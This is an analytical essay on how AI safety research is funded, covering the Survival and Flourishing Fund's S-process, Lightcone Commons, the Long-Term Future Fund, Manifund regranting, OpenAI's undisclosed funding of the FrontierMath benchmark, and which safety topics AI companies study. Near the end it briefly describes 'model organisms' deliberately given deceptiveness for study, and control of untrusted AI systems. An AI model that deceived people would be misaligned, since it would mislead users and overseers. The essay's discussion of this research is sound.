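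## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: several evaluators, separate choices

A second funder can fund a good proposal that the first wrongly rejected, as long as the two make different mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to get this benefit by giving several evaluators separate budgets, although most of the money comes from one donor, Jaan Tallinn. He was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Through the fund he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). A separate organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the grant rounds.

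### From value curves to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) together describe the main steps. Mowshowitz has taken part in the process four times.

1. Each evaluator draws a value curve for each applicant she wants to fund. The curve gives the value of the next dollar to that applicant, which normally falls as the applicant gets more money.
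2. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, to show how much he values the next dollar spent on each one's advice.
4. The software has the evaluators take turns. At each turn, an evaluator gives a little money to the applicant whose next dollar she values most, after counting what others have already given.
5. The donor looks at the result and can make final adjustments.

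Suppose six evaluators have $300,000 each, and one of them loves a project that the other five dislike. She values its first dollar at 9, and the value falls steadily to zero at $300,000. She values the first dollar to a second project at 6, and this also falls to zero at $300,000. If she gives x thousand dollars to the first project and y thousand to the second, she runs out of money when

9 − 0.03x = 6 − 0.02y, with x + y = 300.

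She therefore gives $180,000 to the project she loves and $120,000 to the other. At those amounts, she values the next dollar to either project at 3.6. If her colleagues had already given the second project $150,000, she would give the first one $240,000 instead.

Other methods would treat her favourite project very differently. In the table's hypothetical example, her five colleagues value its first dollar at only 1, and all six evaluators value the second project's first dollar at 6.

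| Method | Result for the project she loves | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One vote for, five against | $0 |
| Averaged scores | (9 + 5 × 1) / 6 = 2.3, against 6 for the second project | $0 if higher-scoring projects use up the money |
| S-process | She pays from her own budget | $180,000 to $240,000 |

The fund's 2025 results give a rough idea of what averaging does. That year the software added an artificial evaluator whose curves averaged those of the twelve human evaluators. The artificial evaluator gave nothing to 57 of the 88 projects on the fund's list. These included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.6 million in all, and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA and received $1.5 million. But the artificial evaluator had only $3.6 million to spend, and some of the 57 may have got nothing from it because the human evaluators had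 already met their needs.

The donor sets the evaluators' budgets by the same logic. Suppose he values the first dollar spent as one evaluator advises at 10, and that value falls by 2 with each million spent. For a second evaluator, the value starts at 6 and falls by 1 with each million. If he has $5 million, he gives the first evaluator $3 million and the second $2 million, because he then values the next dollar given to either at 4.

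Tallinn keeps more control this way than he would by endowing several foundations. The evaluators' budgets are not final until the end of the round, so anyone who wants to direct more money has to persuade him. An evaluator who thinks his priorities are mistaken has some reason to soften her criticism, much like a grantee waiting for a renewal.

Applications also pass through a common filter before the evaluators make their separate choices. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant, a quick award approved by someone chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add an application without one, but they rarely do.

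### The Freedom and Fairness Tracks

In 2025 the fund divided its evaluators into a Main Track and two specialised tracks. The Freedom Track covers how to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and the Fairness Track covers how AI could empower people who have little power. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists privacy and private property among the Freedom Track's concerns, and monopolies and inclusive governance among the Fairness Track's. Libertarians and people on the left could each find something to support, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

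The three Fairness evaluators were Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár had studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The Freedom Track had Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and an anonymous evaluator. The Main Track had Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two anonymous members.

| Track in 2025 | Evaluators | Estimate | Amount recommended | Average per evaluator |
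|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |

The Freedom and Fairness Tracks had the same number of evaluators and the same estimate, but Freedom directed nearly eight times as much money, most likely because Tallinn valued its evaluators' advice more. Matching pledges, which are promises to match money that a grantee raises elsewhere, may also have contributed, because the software gave a boost to applicants who accepted them. Two of the Freedom evaluators' favourites, MIRI and the research organisation PIBBSS, received most of their money this way.

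The Freedom Track's name was a poor guide to what it funded. Its largest recommendation was $1.56 million for MIRI, a long-established AI safety organisation. Applicants who asked for the Freedom evaluators' attention received $11.8 million from all tracks combined, so at least $2 million of the Freedom Track's $14 million must have gone to applicants who had not. The fund acknowledges that evaluators crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks became less meaningful.

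The tracks did support work that might otherwise have gone unfunded. Of the 88 projects, 33 had backing from only one track, and they received about $5.5 million, or 16 per cent of the money. Only the Fairness evaluators supported the AI & Democracy Foundation and a laboratory for responsible AI at Cornell University. However, a track may have given nothing to a project it liked because another track had already given enough, so the figure of 33 probably overstates how much the tracks disagreed.

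A track's estimate does not guarantee it any money. The Fairness track received less than the low end of its estimated range, although the round as a whole far exceeded its estimate. A donor who wanted to protect a minority outlook could promise each track a minimum before seeing its recommendations. But this would limit the donor's freedom to withhold money from unconvincing evaluators, and that freedom is part of the S-process's appeal to donors.

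The Survival and Flourishing Fund often spends more than it expects. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* report spending of $19.9 million in the main round of 2024, against an estimate of $5–15 million. For 2026, the fund raised its estimate for the Main Track to $10–20 million and left the estimates for the other two tracks at $2–4 million each.

Shapira served on the Main Track in 2026, and the blogger Scott Alexander announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would also help evaluate that year's applications. The fund changes its evaluators between rounds, so a rejected applicant may face different people the next year. But Mowshowitz, Shapira and Alexander write for overlapping audiences that already follow debates about AI risk, so even evaluators with different politics may know the same applicants and overlook the same others.

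The fund also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, to reach work that earlier rounds had not supported. Each would have its own evaluators and $2–4 million. This widens the range of causes more than the range of ideas in AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the fund's recipients from their websites and estimated that about 86 per cent of the 2025 money went to AI.

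### How closely evaluators examine applications

Separate judgements are less useful if evaluators lack the time to make them carefully. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a Main Track evaluator from the 2026 round argues that the S-process is an attractive idea but the fund carries it out badly. The organisers had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The applications were so long that the evaluator thinks they personally read none in full, and evaluators often worked from AI-written summaries.

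The evaluator also doubted that the curves always matched the opinions of the people who drew them. One experienced colleague had drawn curves on which extra money became worthless at $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed some of them after the evaluator objected. Another evaluator, who thought they might be the colleague in question, replied that the curves had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

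The organisers corrected several details in a reply. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide the proposals among themselves. The fund does interview its users, contrary to what the evaluator had assumed. A bug that had kept people from completing the skim affected three proposals, and the organisers fixed it within a day of hearing about it. They also found one note that the software had reverted to an earlier version and three that it had cut short.

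Even with these corrections, evaluators have little time for each proposal. The evaluator recalls being asked to spend an hour on the skim, which would allow 18 seconds for each of 200 proposals. If the other 29 hours were all spent on the required 50 proposals, each would get about 35 minutes, with no time left for meetings. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

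Evaluators in a hurry are likely to trust names they already know, which makes the process less open to newcomers than its design suggests. Professional grantmakers can follow an organisation for years, but many of the fund's evaluators are new to grantmaking. They also lack other funders' private information, so they may not know about a serious problem that led Coefficient Giving to reject an applicant.

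Applicants wait about five months from the deadline to a decision. The organisers point out that speculation grants are meant to speed up funding, and that the fund approved over $8 million of them in April and May 2026. They are also wary that a shorter application could attract more careless proposals. Even so, the critical evaluator thought the fund's decisions probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

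### The advisory panel and the limits on advocacy

SFC can refuse to handle a grant that evaluators recommend. It says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps make, and is most likely to refuse when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026 it invited organisations to review 30 to 35 contested or potentially risky proposals, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain.

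Nine organisations took part, all of which SFC had worked with or recommended for funding. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy organisation. Three of the four had received recommendations in 2025, worth $919,000 for FAR.AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety.

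SFC consults panel members because people who work in an area can help judge what might go wrong there. They may also compete with the applicant for money and staff, or the applicant may criticize them. SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but reveals individual answers only to its staff and the donors. This secrecy lets panel members speak frankly about people they know, but it also prevents an applicant from pointing out that a particular member has a conflict of interest.

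SFC at first told evaluators that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. It later said this was a miscommunication, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. SFC also said the panel's opinions were not binding, but it used them in deciding which grants to facilitate and which to object to. SFC did not name the grants it declined in its explanation, so outsiders cannot check whether it mainly declined dangerous projects or unpopular ones.

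The fund also tried to limit its support for advocacy. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by one of the fund's evaluators, called its eligibility policies confusing and said they wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and could exclude good projects. The limits fit poorly with Tallinn's priorities. According to Shapira, these include liability laws, speed limits on training AI systems and a global off switch, and governments are unlikely to adopt such measures unless someone advocates for them.

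The second evaluator wrote that the fund had suggested they wait to discuss their greatest concern until the fund had settled its policy in September. They agreed and did not say what the concern was, though they publicly endorsed a long list of other complaints. If even someone with a say over the money will postpone criticism at the fund's request, applicants who need the money may decide to do so on their own.

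The fund has taken some steps to make grantees less dependent on it. Matching pledges, which made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025, are partly meant to give grantees more sources of income. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) contains recommendations beyond what Tallinn was willing to pay for, so that other donors could take them up.

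### Lightcone Commons and its rule for sharing costs

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open the S-process to any number of donors. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped develop the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025. Donors can follow evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. They see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, and can leave if they dislike the result.

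When several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has a budget of $10 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first pays $66,667 and the second $33,333. The second donor then pays another $50,000 alone to bring the grant to $150,000, for a total of $83,333.

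The rule is meant to solve a problem that Lightcone Commons describes, in which each donor waits for the others to pay first so as to save money for projects that only they care about. Donors still have a reason to understate their interest in a project. If the second donor claimed to have no interest, the first would pay the full $100,000, and the second would save $83,000, though the project would receive a smaller grant. Mowshowitz thinks that people can game the system somewhat, but not without others noticing.

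Habryka made several changes that address complaints about the older fund. Applicants complete four required sections, rounds run every three months, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. There are no special tracks, but a sponsor can still encourage work on a topic, as the non-profit Ought does through Lightcone Commons' page *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Those applications also enter the general round, so applicants gain an opportunity without losing the others.

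Donors and evaluators on Lightcone Commons cannot block one another's grants. Its non-profit can refuse to process a payment, but the donor can send the money directly. Applicants therefore need to convince only one donor, even if every other participant dislikes what they plan to say. This should help critics more than a system in which the people or groups they criticize can object to a grant.

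The system still has gatekeepers, because Habryka selects the evaluators except for those a donor brings in. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money given on their recommendations, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. This rewards evaluators for gaining donors' trust, which they may do through good judgement or by telling donors what they like to hear. Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants by mid-November 2026, but assessing their value will take much longer.

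### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each donor fund a project without the others' approval is dangerous when the project can harm people outside the group that funds it. If many donors can act alone, the one who most overestimates the project decides whether it goes ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if every donor means well and is usually right.

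Suppose six evaluators judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one supports it is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent.

Requiring more supporters reduces this risk but also makes good but unusual projects harder to fund. The next table compares the harmful project with a good one that each evaluator has a one-in-six chance of recognising.

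| Supporters needed out of six | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the unusual good project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 67% |
| Two | 11% | 26% |
| Four | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring support from a majority of evaluators makes funding very unlikely for both harmful projects and unusual good ones. Requiring two supporters may be a sensible compromise when a mistake would be serious. One supporter should be enough when the worst outcome is wasted money, as with a dull but harmless theory paper, because the donor bears most of the loss.

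Vetoes create the opposite problem. If each of nine organisations had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, and any one of them could block it, the project would be blocked 61 per cent of the time. It therefore mattered whether SFC's panel advised or decided, because an advisory panel can point out a danger without letting its most pessimistic member block the project.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed several remedies. People can share their information before anyone acts, or agree to follow the group's decision. Someone who has to decide alone can also ask what it means that nobody else was willing to act. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as harmful, and evaluators support 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of harmful ones. An evaluator who supports the project should think it 86 per cent likely to be good. If she learns that five equally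 capable colleagues independently rejected it, she should lower that estimate to 9 per cent.

She should defer to her colleagues much less if they seldom recognise good work of this kind. If she and her colleagues each support only one in six good projects of an unusual type, and 10 per cent of harmful ones, a project she approves is about 63 per cent likely to be good. Rejections from five colleagues lower this only to 53 per cent.

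Lightcone Commons makes the first remedy easier because evaluators can read and question one another's reasons, though nobody has to take them into account. SFC goes further by reserving the right to refuse. This protects better against a plainly hazardous project, such as one that would publish a way to remove an AI system's safeguards. It is harder to apply to a campaign to stop AI development, which one panel member may consider reckless and another the most useful thing the fund could support.

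## Small open grants and regranting in AI safety

Large funders seldom make grants small enough for one person to try out an idea. When Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, its median AI safety grant was about $257,000. The median at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was about $25,000, enough for a few months of independent research or retraining. The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, and many people and organisations in AI safety got their first funding from it.

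### The Long-Term Future Fund

In the early years, a handful of managers judged applications together. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* describes a round that stayed open for about a month, then reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers combined independent votes with discussion to reach a consensus. The report also explains individual grants, such as $17,900 for a two-day workshop on careers in AI governance for European effective altruists.

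A new chair took over the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2021 and replaced its three annual funding rounds with rolling applications. The LTFF made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 between March 2022 and March 2023. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs. Six managers working six hours a week would have had about two hours for each of the 878 applications. By then, only one manager and the chair reviewed most of them. The departing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

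Applicants whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could get a second opinion from the LTFF, but the two funders were not fully independent. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and gave it another $3.1 million in 2023, when the LTFF made grants of $6.67 million. The LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. A former manager, commenting on the chair's retrospective, welcomed the prospect of more independence.

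### Why the managers closed it

The LTFF gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025, across 20 grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. These figures come from a public database, and the LTFF had stopped requiring every grantee to appear in it, so the real fall may have been smaller. A shortage of money doesn't seem to explain why the LTFF closed in August 2026, since it still had about $3.7 million, three times the total of its public grants in 2025.

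The departing lead gives other reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Newer funders had started making many of the same kinds of grants, and the managers thought their other work was more useful. The LTFF's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, also carried the legal risk of the fund's grants. Some of the grants that most excited the lead, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics, were legally complicated or could harm the host's reputation. Over time the lead began to consider only grants the host could comfortably handle, which could happen without the host rejecting anything and without applicants knowing.

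The closing post also defends part-time grantmakers, arguing that people who spend most of their week on research or running an organisation may recognise a neglected idea that a full-time grantmaker would miss. The former chair had found that part-timers struggled to meet deadlines, and took the blame for much of the delay. EA Funds chose full-time staff for the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. None of its grants were public by 1 November 2026, so it is too early to say whether full-time staff choose differently.

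About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, whose founder, Oliver Habryka, was also an LTFF manager. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter replied that the greater risk was bias in who got the money, because in a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

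### Many budgets, one source of money

Regranting means giving individuals budgets from which to make grants on their own judgment. It removes the committee, so an applicant with an unusual project needs to convince only one person. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 people regranting budgets, typically of about $250,000 to a few million dollars.

By one estimate, the Future Fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022, including grants that regrantors did not choose. It gave $5 million to the non-profit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. When FTX went bankrupt in November, every regrantor lost their budget. Many people who had received grants after 11 August had to return the money.

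The regrantors had been free to disagree with one another, but they all depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Suppose each donor has a 5 per cent chance of going bankrupt in a given year. If one donor finances 100 regrantors, there is a 5 per cent chance that they all lose their budgets that year. If ten equal donors finance ten regrantors each, and their bankruptcies are independent, the chance that at least half of the regrantors lose their budgets is less than 1 in 10,000. The average loss is the same in both cases, but with ten donors, a grantee who loses one source of funding can probably find another.

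However, donors' fortunes may be linked. Austin Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund in 2023, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that both Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. If so, a crash in that value could shrink several funders' budgets at once.

Manifund runs a smaller regranting programme than FTX did and publishes who gave what. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, regrantors spent $2.0 million on 146 grants. The largest recipient was Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors. Regrantors can also invite applications, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda did before giving Forethought $200,000 of this total.

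Regrantors' separate budgets can help an organisation that a dominant funder avoids. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure a total of $135,000, and two of them mentioned that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. One of the two also disclosed that their employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Regrantors often know a grantee well because they work together, which gives them better information but also a reason to be generous.

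Anyone can also post a proposal on Manifund's public platform, where donors choose projects directly. In the first ten months of 2026, about 167 projects received $7.05 million through the platform. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which doesn't take open applications itself, gave $2.77 million of that, or 39 per cent. A platform open to every donor can therefore still rely heavily on one.

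### How many applicants get money

In 2026 Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* invited proposals to reduce existential risk from AI, offering grants of $5,000 to $50,000. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, provided the money. The organisers received 581 applications and funded 33. The training organisation BlueDot Impact makes many more grants, but smaller ones. The table compares these programmes with the LTFF and Manifund's regrantors.

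| Programme | Applications | Grants | Amount | Average grant | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3m | $38,000 | 16% |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1m | $35,000 | 30% |
| Manifund regrantors, 2025 cycle | no figure | 146 | $2.0m | $14,000 | no figure |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | $1.0m | $30,300 | 6% |
| BlueDot Impact, to 1 November 2026 | no figure | 1,276 | $9.15m | $7,200 | no figure |

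BlueDot's total includes grants for biosecurity. It made almost all of its grants in 2026, at a rate of about four a day. Without the number of applications, it is unclear whether BlueDot made 1,276 grants because it approves applications more readily than the other funders or because it receives more of them. In September 2026 Coefficient, already a large donor to BlueDot, transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a further grant to support it. BlueDot's many small grants may therefore still depend on Coefficient's decision to fund it.

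Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 projects, and 33 projects received money. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the average grant size would have cost another $1.76 million. Many projects were rejected because the budget was limited, not because they were judged to be bad. A lottery among the 91 would have been one way to choose.

### Whether openness brought variety

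Some of these grants went to projects that a conventional research funder would probably not support. Manifund's regrantors paid for a musical about AI safety and a fellowship for bloggers. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research, gave $97,000 of the $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. A committee that averaged its members' scores might well have rejected the film.

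About 56 per cent of what Manifund's regrantors spent in the 2025 cycle went to just eight projects, seven of which had support from more than one regrantor. Films, musicals and blogs add variety in format more than in outlook, since they can all spread the same view of AI risk. The grantmaking.ai round was open to individuals without an organisation, but only for work on existential risk. Leech, one of its three judges, did ask for critiques, which gave sceptics some reason to apply.

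All three judges in that round, Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, were already Manifund regrantors, so an applicant they had turned down at Manifund could face the same people at grantmaking.ai. Notices for the round also appeared in familiar places, on LessWrong and in *Open Thread 441* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Reviewers could see one another's scores. In the comments on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, a reader warned that reviewers might follow early opinions or recognisable names, and an organiser said the team had considered hiding the scores.

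Successful grants can also make the people who judge applications more alike. The former LTFF chair named the training programme MATS and the forecasting company Manifold Markets among the fund's best grants. Kidd runs MATS, and Chen came from Manifold Markets before founding Manifund and advising grantmaking.ai. The LTFF helped to build organisations whose leaders now decide who gets small grants. In Holman and Bruner's model of drug research, newcomers copied the methods of the best-funded researchers. People who received early grants may similarly pass on their taste, even if they choose as fairly as they can.

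A former LTFF manager who left to deal with the aftermath of FTX decided not to return, partly because of doubts about moving money "primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. The manager thought the LTFF had recruited from too narrow a pool and should hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. A reviewer can check a friend's former colleague with one message, but may need several calls and references to assess a stranger. Applicants with connections therefore have an advantage when reviewers are short of time, even if anyone can apply.

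Better records would show how much knowing a fund manager affects an applicant's chances. The Long-Term Future Fund's most recent narrative report covers grants up to March 2024, and its chair had earlier stopped requiring detailed reports so that managers could spend their time on applications. EA Funds commissioned a retrospective evaluation of some grants but was unhappy with the results. A useful study would record whether each applicant, successful or not, knew a manager before applying.

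In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen looked back at a small round of forecasting projects and concluded that three of them had produced almost all the value. At first, he had thought that one of the three was too geeky and that another might be a scam. These are one person's scores and recollections, but they suggest that a reviewer's first impression is a poor reason to exclude an odd project.

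### What small grants cost

Open calls take up applicants' time as well as reviewers'. If each applicant to grantmaking.ai spent five hours on a proposal, applicants spent 88 hours in total for every grant awarded. BlueDot's application for grants of up to $20,000 takes only about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. But reviewers learn less about a stranger from a short form, so they may again favor people they already know.

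Language models make this worse because anyone can now use them to produce a fluent proposal in minutes. Reviewers can't easily tell whether a machine-written application contains the applicant's own ideas. The grantmaking.ai team screened out 143 of its 581 applications, about a quarter. Alexander's grants programme, which covers many causes, received 654 applications and funded 42. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a few rejected applicants had "LLM psychosis", delusions that develop in conversations with a chatbot. Reviewers can catch most such problems by interviewing applicants, but interviews take time that open funders lack.

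For a researcher who needs $80,000 a year, the average grantmaking.ai award would cover four and a half months and the average BlueDot grant about one. The LTFF took 54 days on average to reply, although half of the applicants in 2022 and early 2023 heard within 29 days. Someone who lives on six-month grants and waits two months for each decision has to reapply after four months and spends a third of her time waiting. This is easier for people with savings, so short grants also affect who stays in the field. Short grants leave a researcher little time between renewals when she can safely publish something her funder would dislike.

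## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

AI companies, unlike most philanthropists, can lose sales, face new regulation or have to delay a product because of a safety finding. Money from the industry reaches safety researchers through three channels. Companies give grants and commission work themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has begun to give away some of the wealth it holds through its stake in OpenAI. Founders, employees and early investors also make gifts as individuals, often from fortunes held in company shares. The companies don't choose the research that the foundation and individual donors fund, but these funders grow richer when the companies do well.

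### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024. The problems had to stay secret because a system trained on them could score well without being good at mathematics. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in shared online editors.

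On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3, which solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. The previous best was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, in a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

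A contractor for Epoch drew attention to this funding in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor wrote that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who was paying, and believed that even some of the paper's named authors hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about the funding. Fortune (2025) and other outlets then reported the story.

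Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch was withholding for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

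Epoch's two accounts of the secrecy differ. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source. Epoch later said that it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only around the time of o3. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI publicly before then, but not why many contributors didn't know that an AI company was involved. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some contributors but not others.

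He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several readers doubted that this was enough, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 20 per cent on such problems, and tests them all on the same 300. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the best score will be about 24 per cent on average. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it gains about 4 points just by choosing. It can't easily do this if it must ask an outsider to run each test.

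That kind of luck could not have raised the score from 2 per cent to 25, and an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished compiling a set of held-back problems. Besiroglu's reply had described that set as though it already existed.

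Even when complete, a set of 50 problems can reliably detect only fairly large differences. If a model scores 25 per cent on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has, its score on the other 50 would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the model's true ability was 15 per cent, the test would probably not show that its score of 25 per cent was inflated.

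The arrangement also affected people who cared little about the score. Some readers of the LessWrong post thought the mathematicians had contributed to help the public see dangerous capabilities coming, but had instead given OpenAI a target to improve against. Another participant thought the value of informing the public probably outweighed any such help to OpenAI, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to keep quiet. The mathematicians could not weigh this tradeoff for themselves without knowing who the client was.

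OpenAI may have paid little for the benchmark. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026 that total $34.6 million. A sponsor that supplies a small part of an organisation's income can still have a lot of control if it owns the organisation's best-known product.

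Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money and access to data before they took part, and to publish such agreements itself. Its website now carries a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch's *What is Epoch* calls the benchmark "commissioned by OpenAI". But Epoch continued to take commissions from OpenAI, which also paid for an expansion with harder problems. Epoch still lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its past and current partners, and says it puts any profit from private work back into its public mission.

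Outsiders also have to trust Epoch AI about the problems themselves, since all but a few are secret. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

### Which safety topics companies have reason to fund

AI companies also influence the field through their own safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the papers into eleven topics and assesses whether work on each would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. The table shows nine of the topics and omits honesty (three papers) and making models forget dangerous knowledge (two papers).

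| Topic | Papers | How it affects a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts skilled staff and may help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Opens up markets where failures are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Remedies could make autonomous systems less useful |
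| Safety by design | 2 | Could mean abandoning the methods behind current products |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could bring bad publicity and legal liability |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control of untrusted systems | 0 | Brings little publicity outside expert circles |

Model organisms are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. This research carries a legal risk for AI companies. If a company has shown in its own laboratory that its kind of product can deceive people, a court may be more willing to find the company negligent when one of its products does so.

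The three largest topics account for 75 per cent of these papers, while the three largest in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at leading conferences account for 72.5 per cent. The two studies use different categories, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that company researchers cover a much narrower range of topics than the rest of the field.

The count also misses some work. Delaney and colleagues included only papers that were on the companies' websites or had a first author at one of the companies, and companies have good reasons not to publish some research. A paper on how to defend a model against attack may help the attackers. The search also missed Google DeepMind's papers on cooperation among AI systems. Researchers at Anthropic pioneered the work on model organisms even though the company's commercial interests seemed to discourage it, so incentives don't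 fully determine what companies study.

Evaluations are a special case because companies have good reason both to pay for them and to want easy ones. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this, because the company still chooses which one to hire. Suppose three honest evaluators use different methods and would fail a new model with probabilities of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Choosing at random would give the company a 30 per cent risk of failure, but it can cut that to 10 per cent by hiring the first evaluator, without asking anyone to change a result. This is industrial selection, as in the drug trials. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to pay for evaluations too, however much the companies spend.

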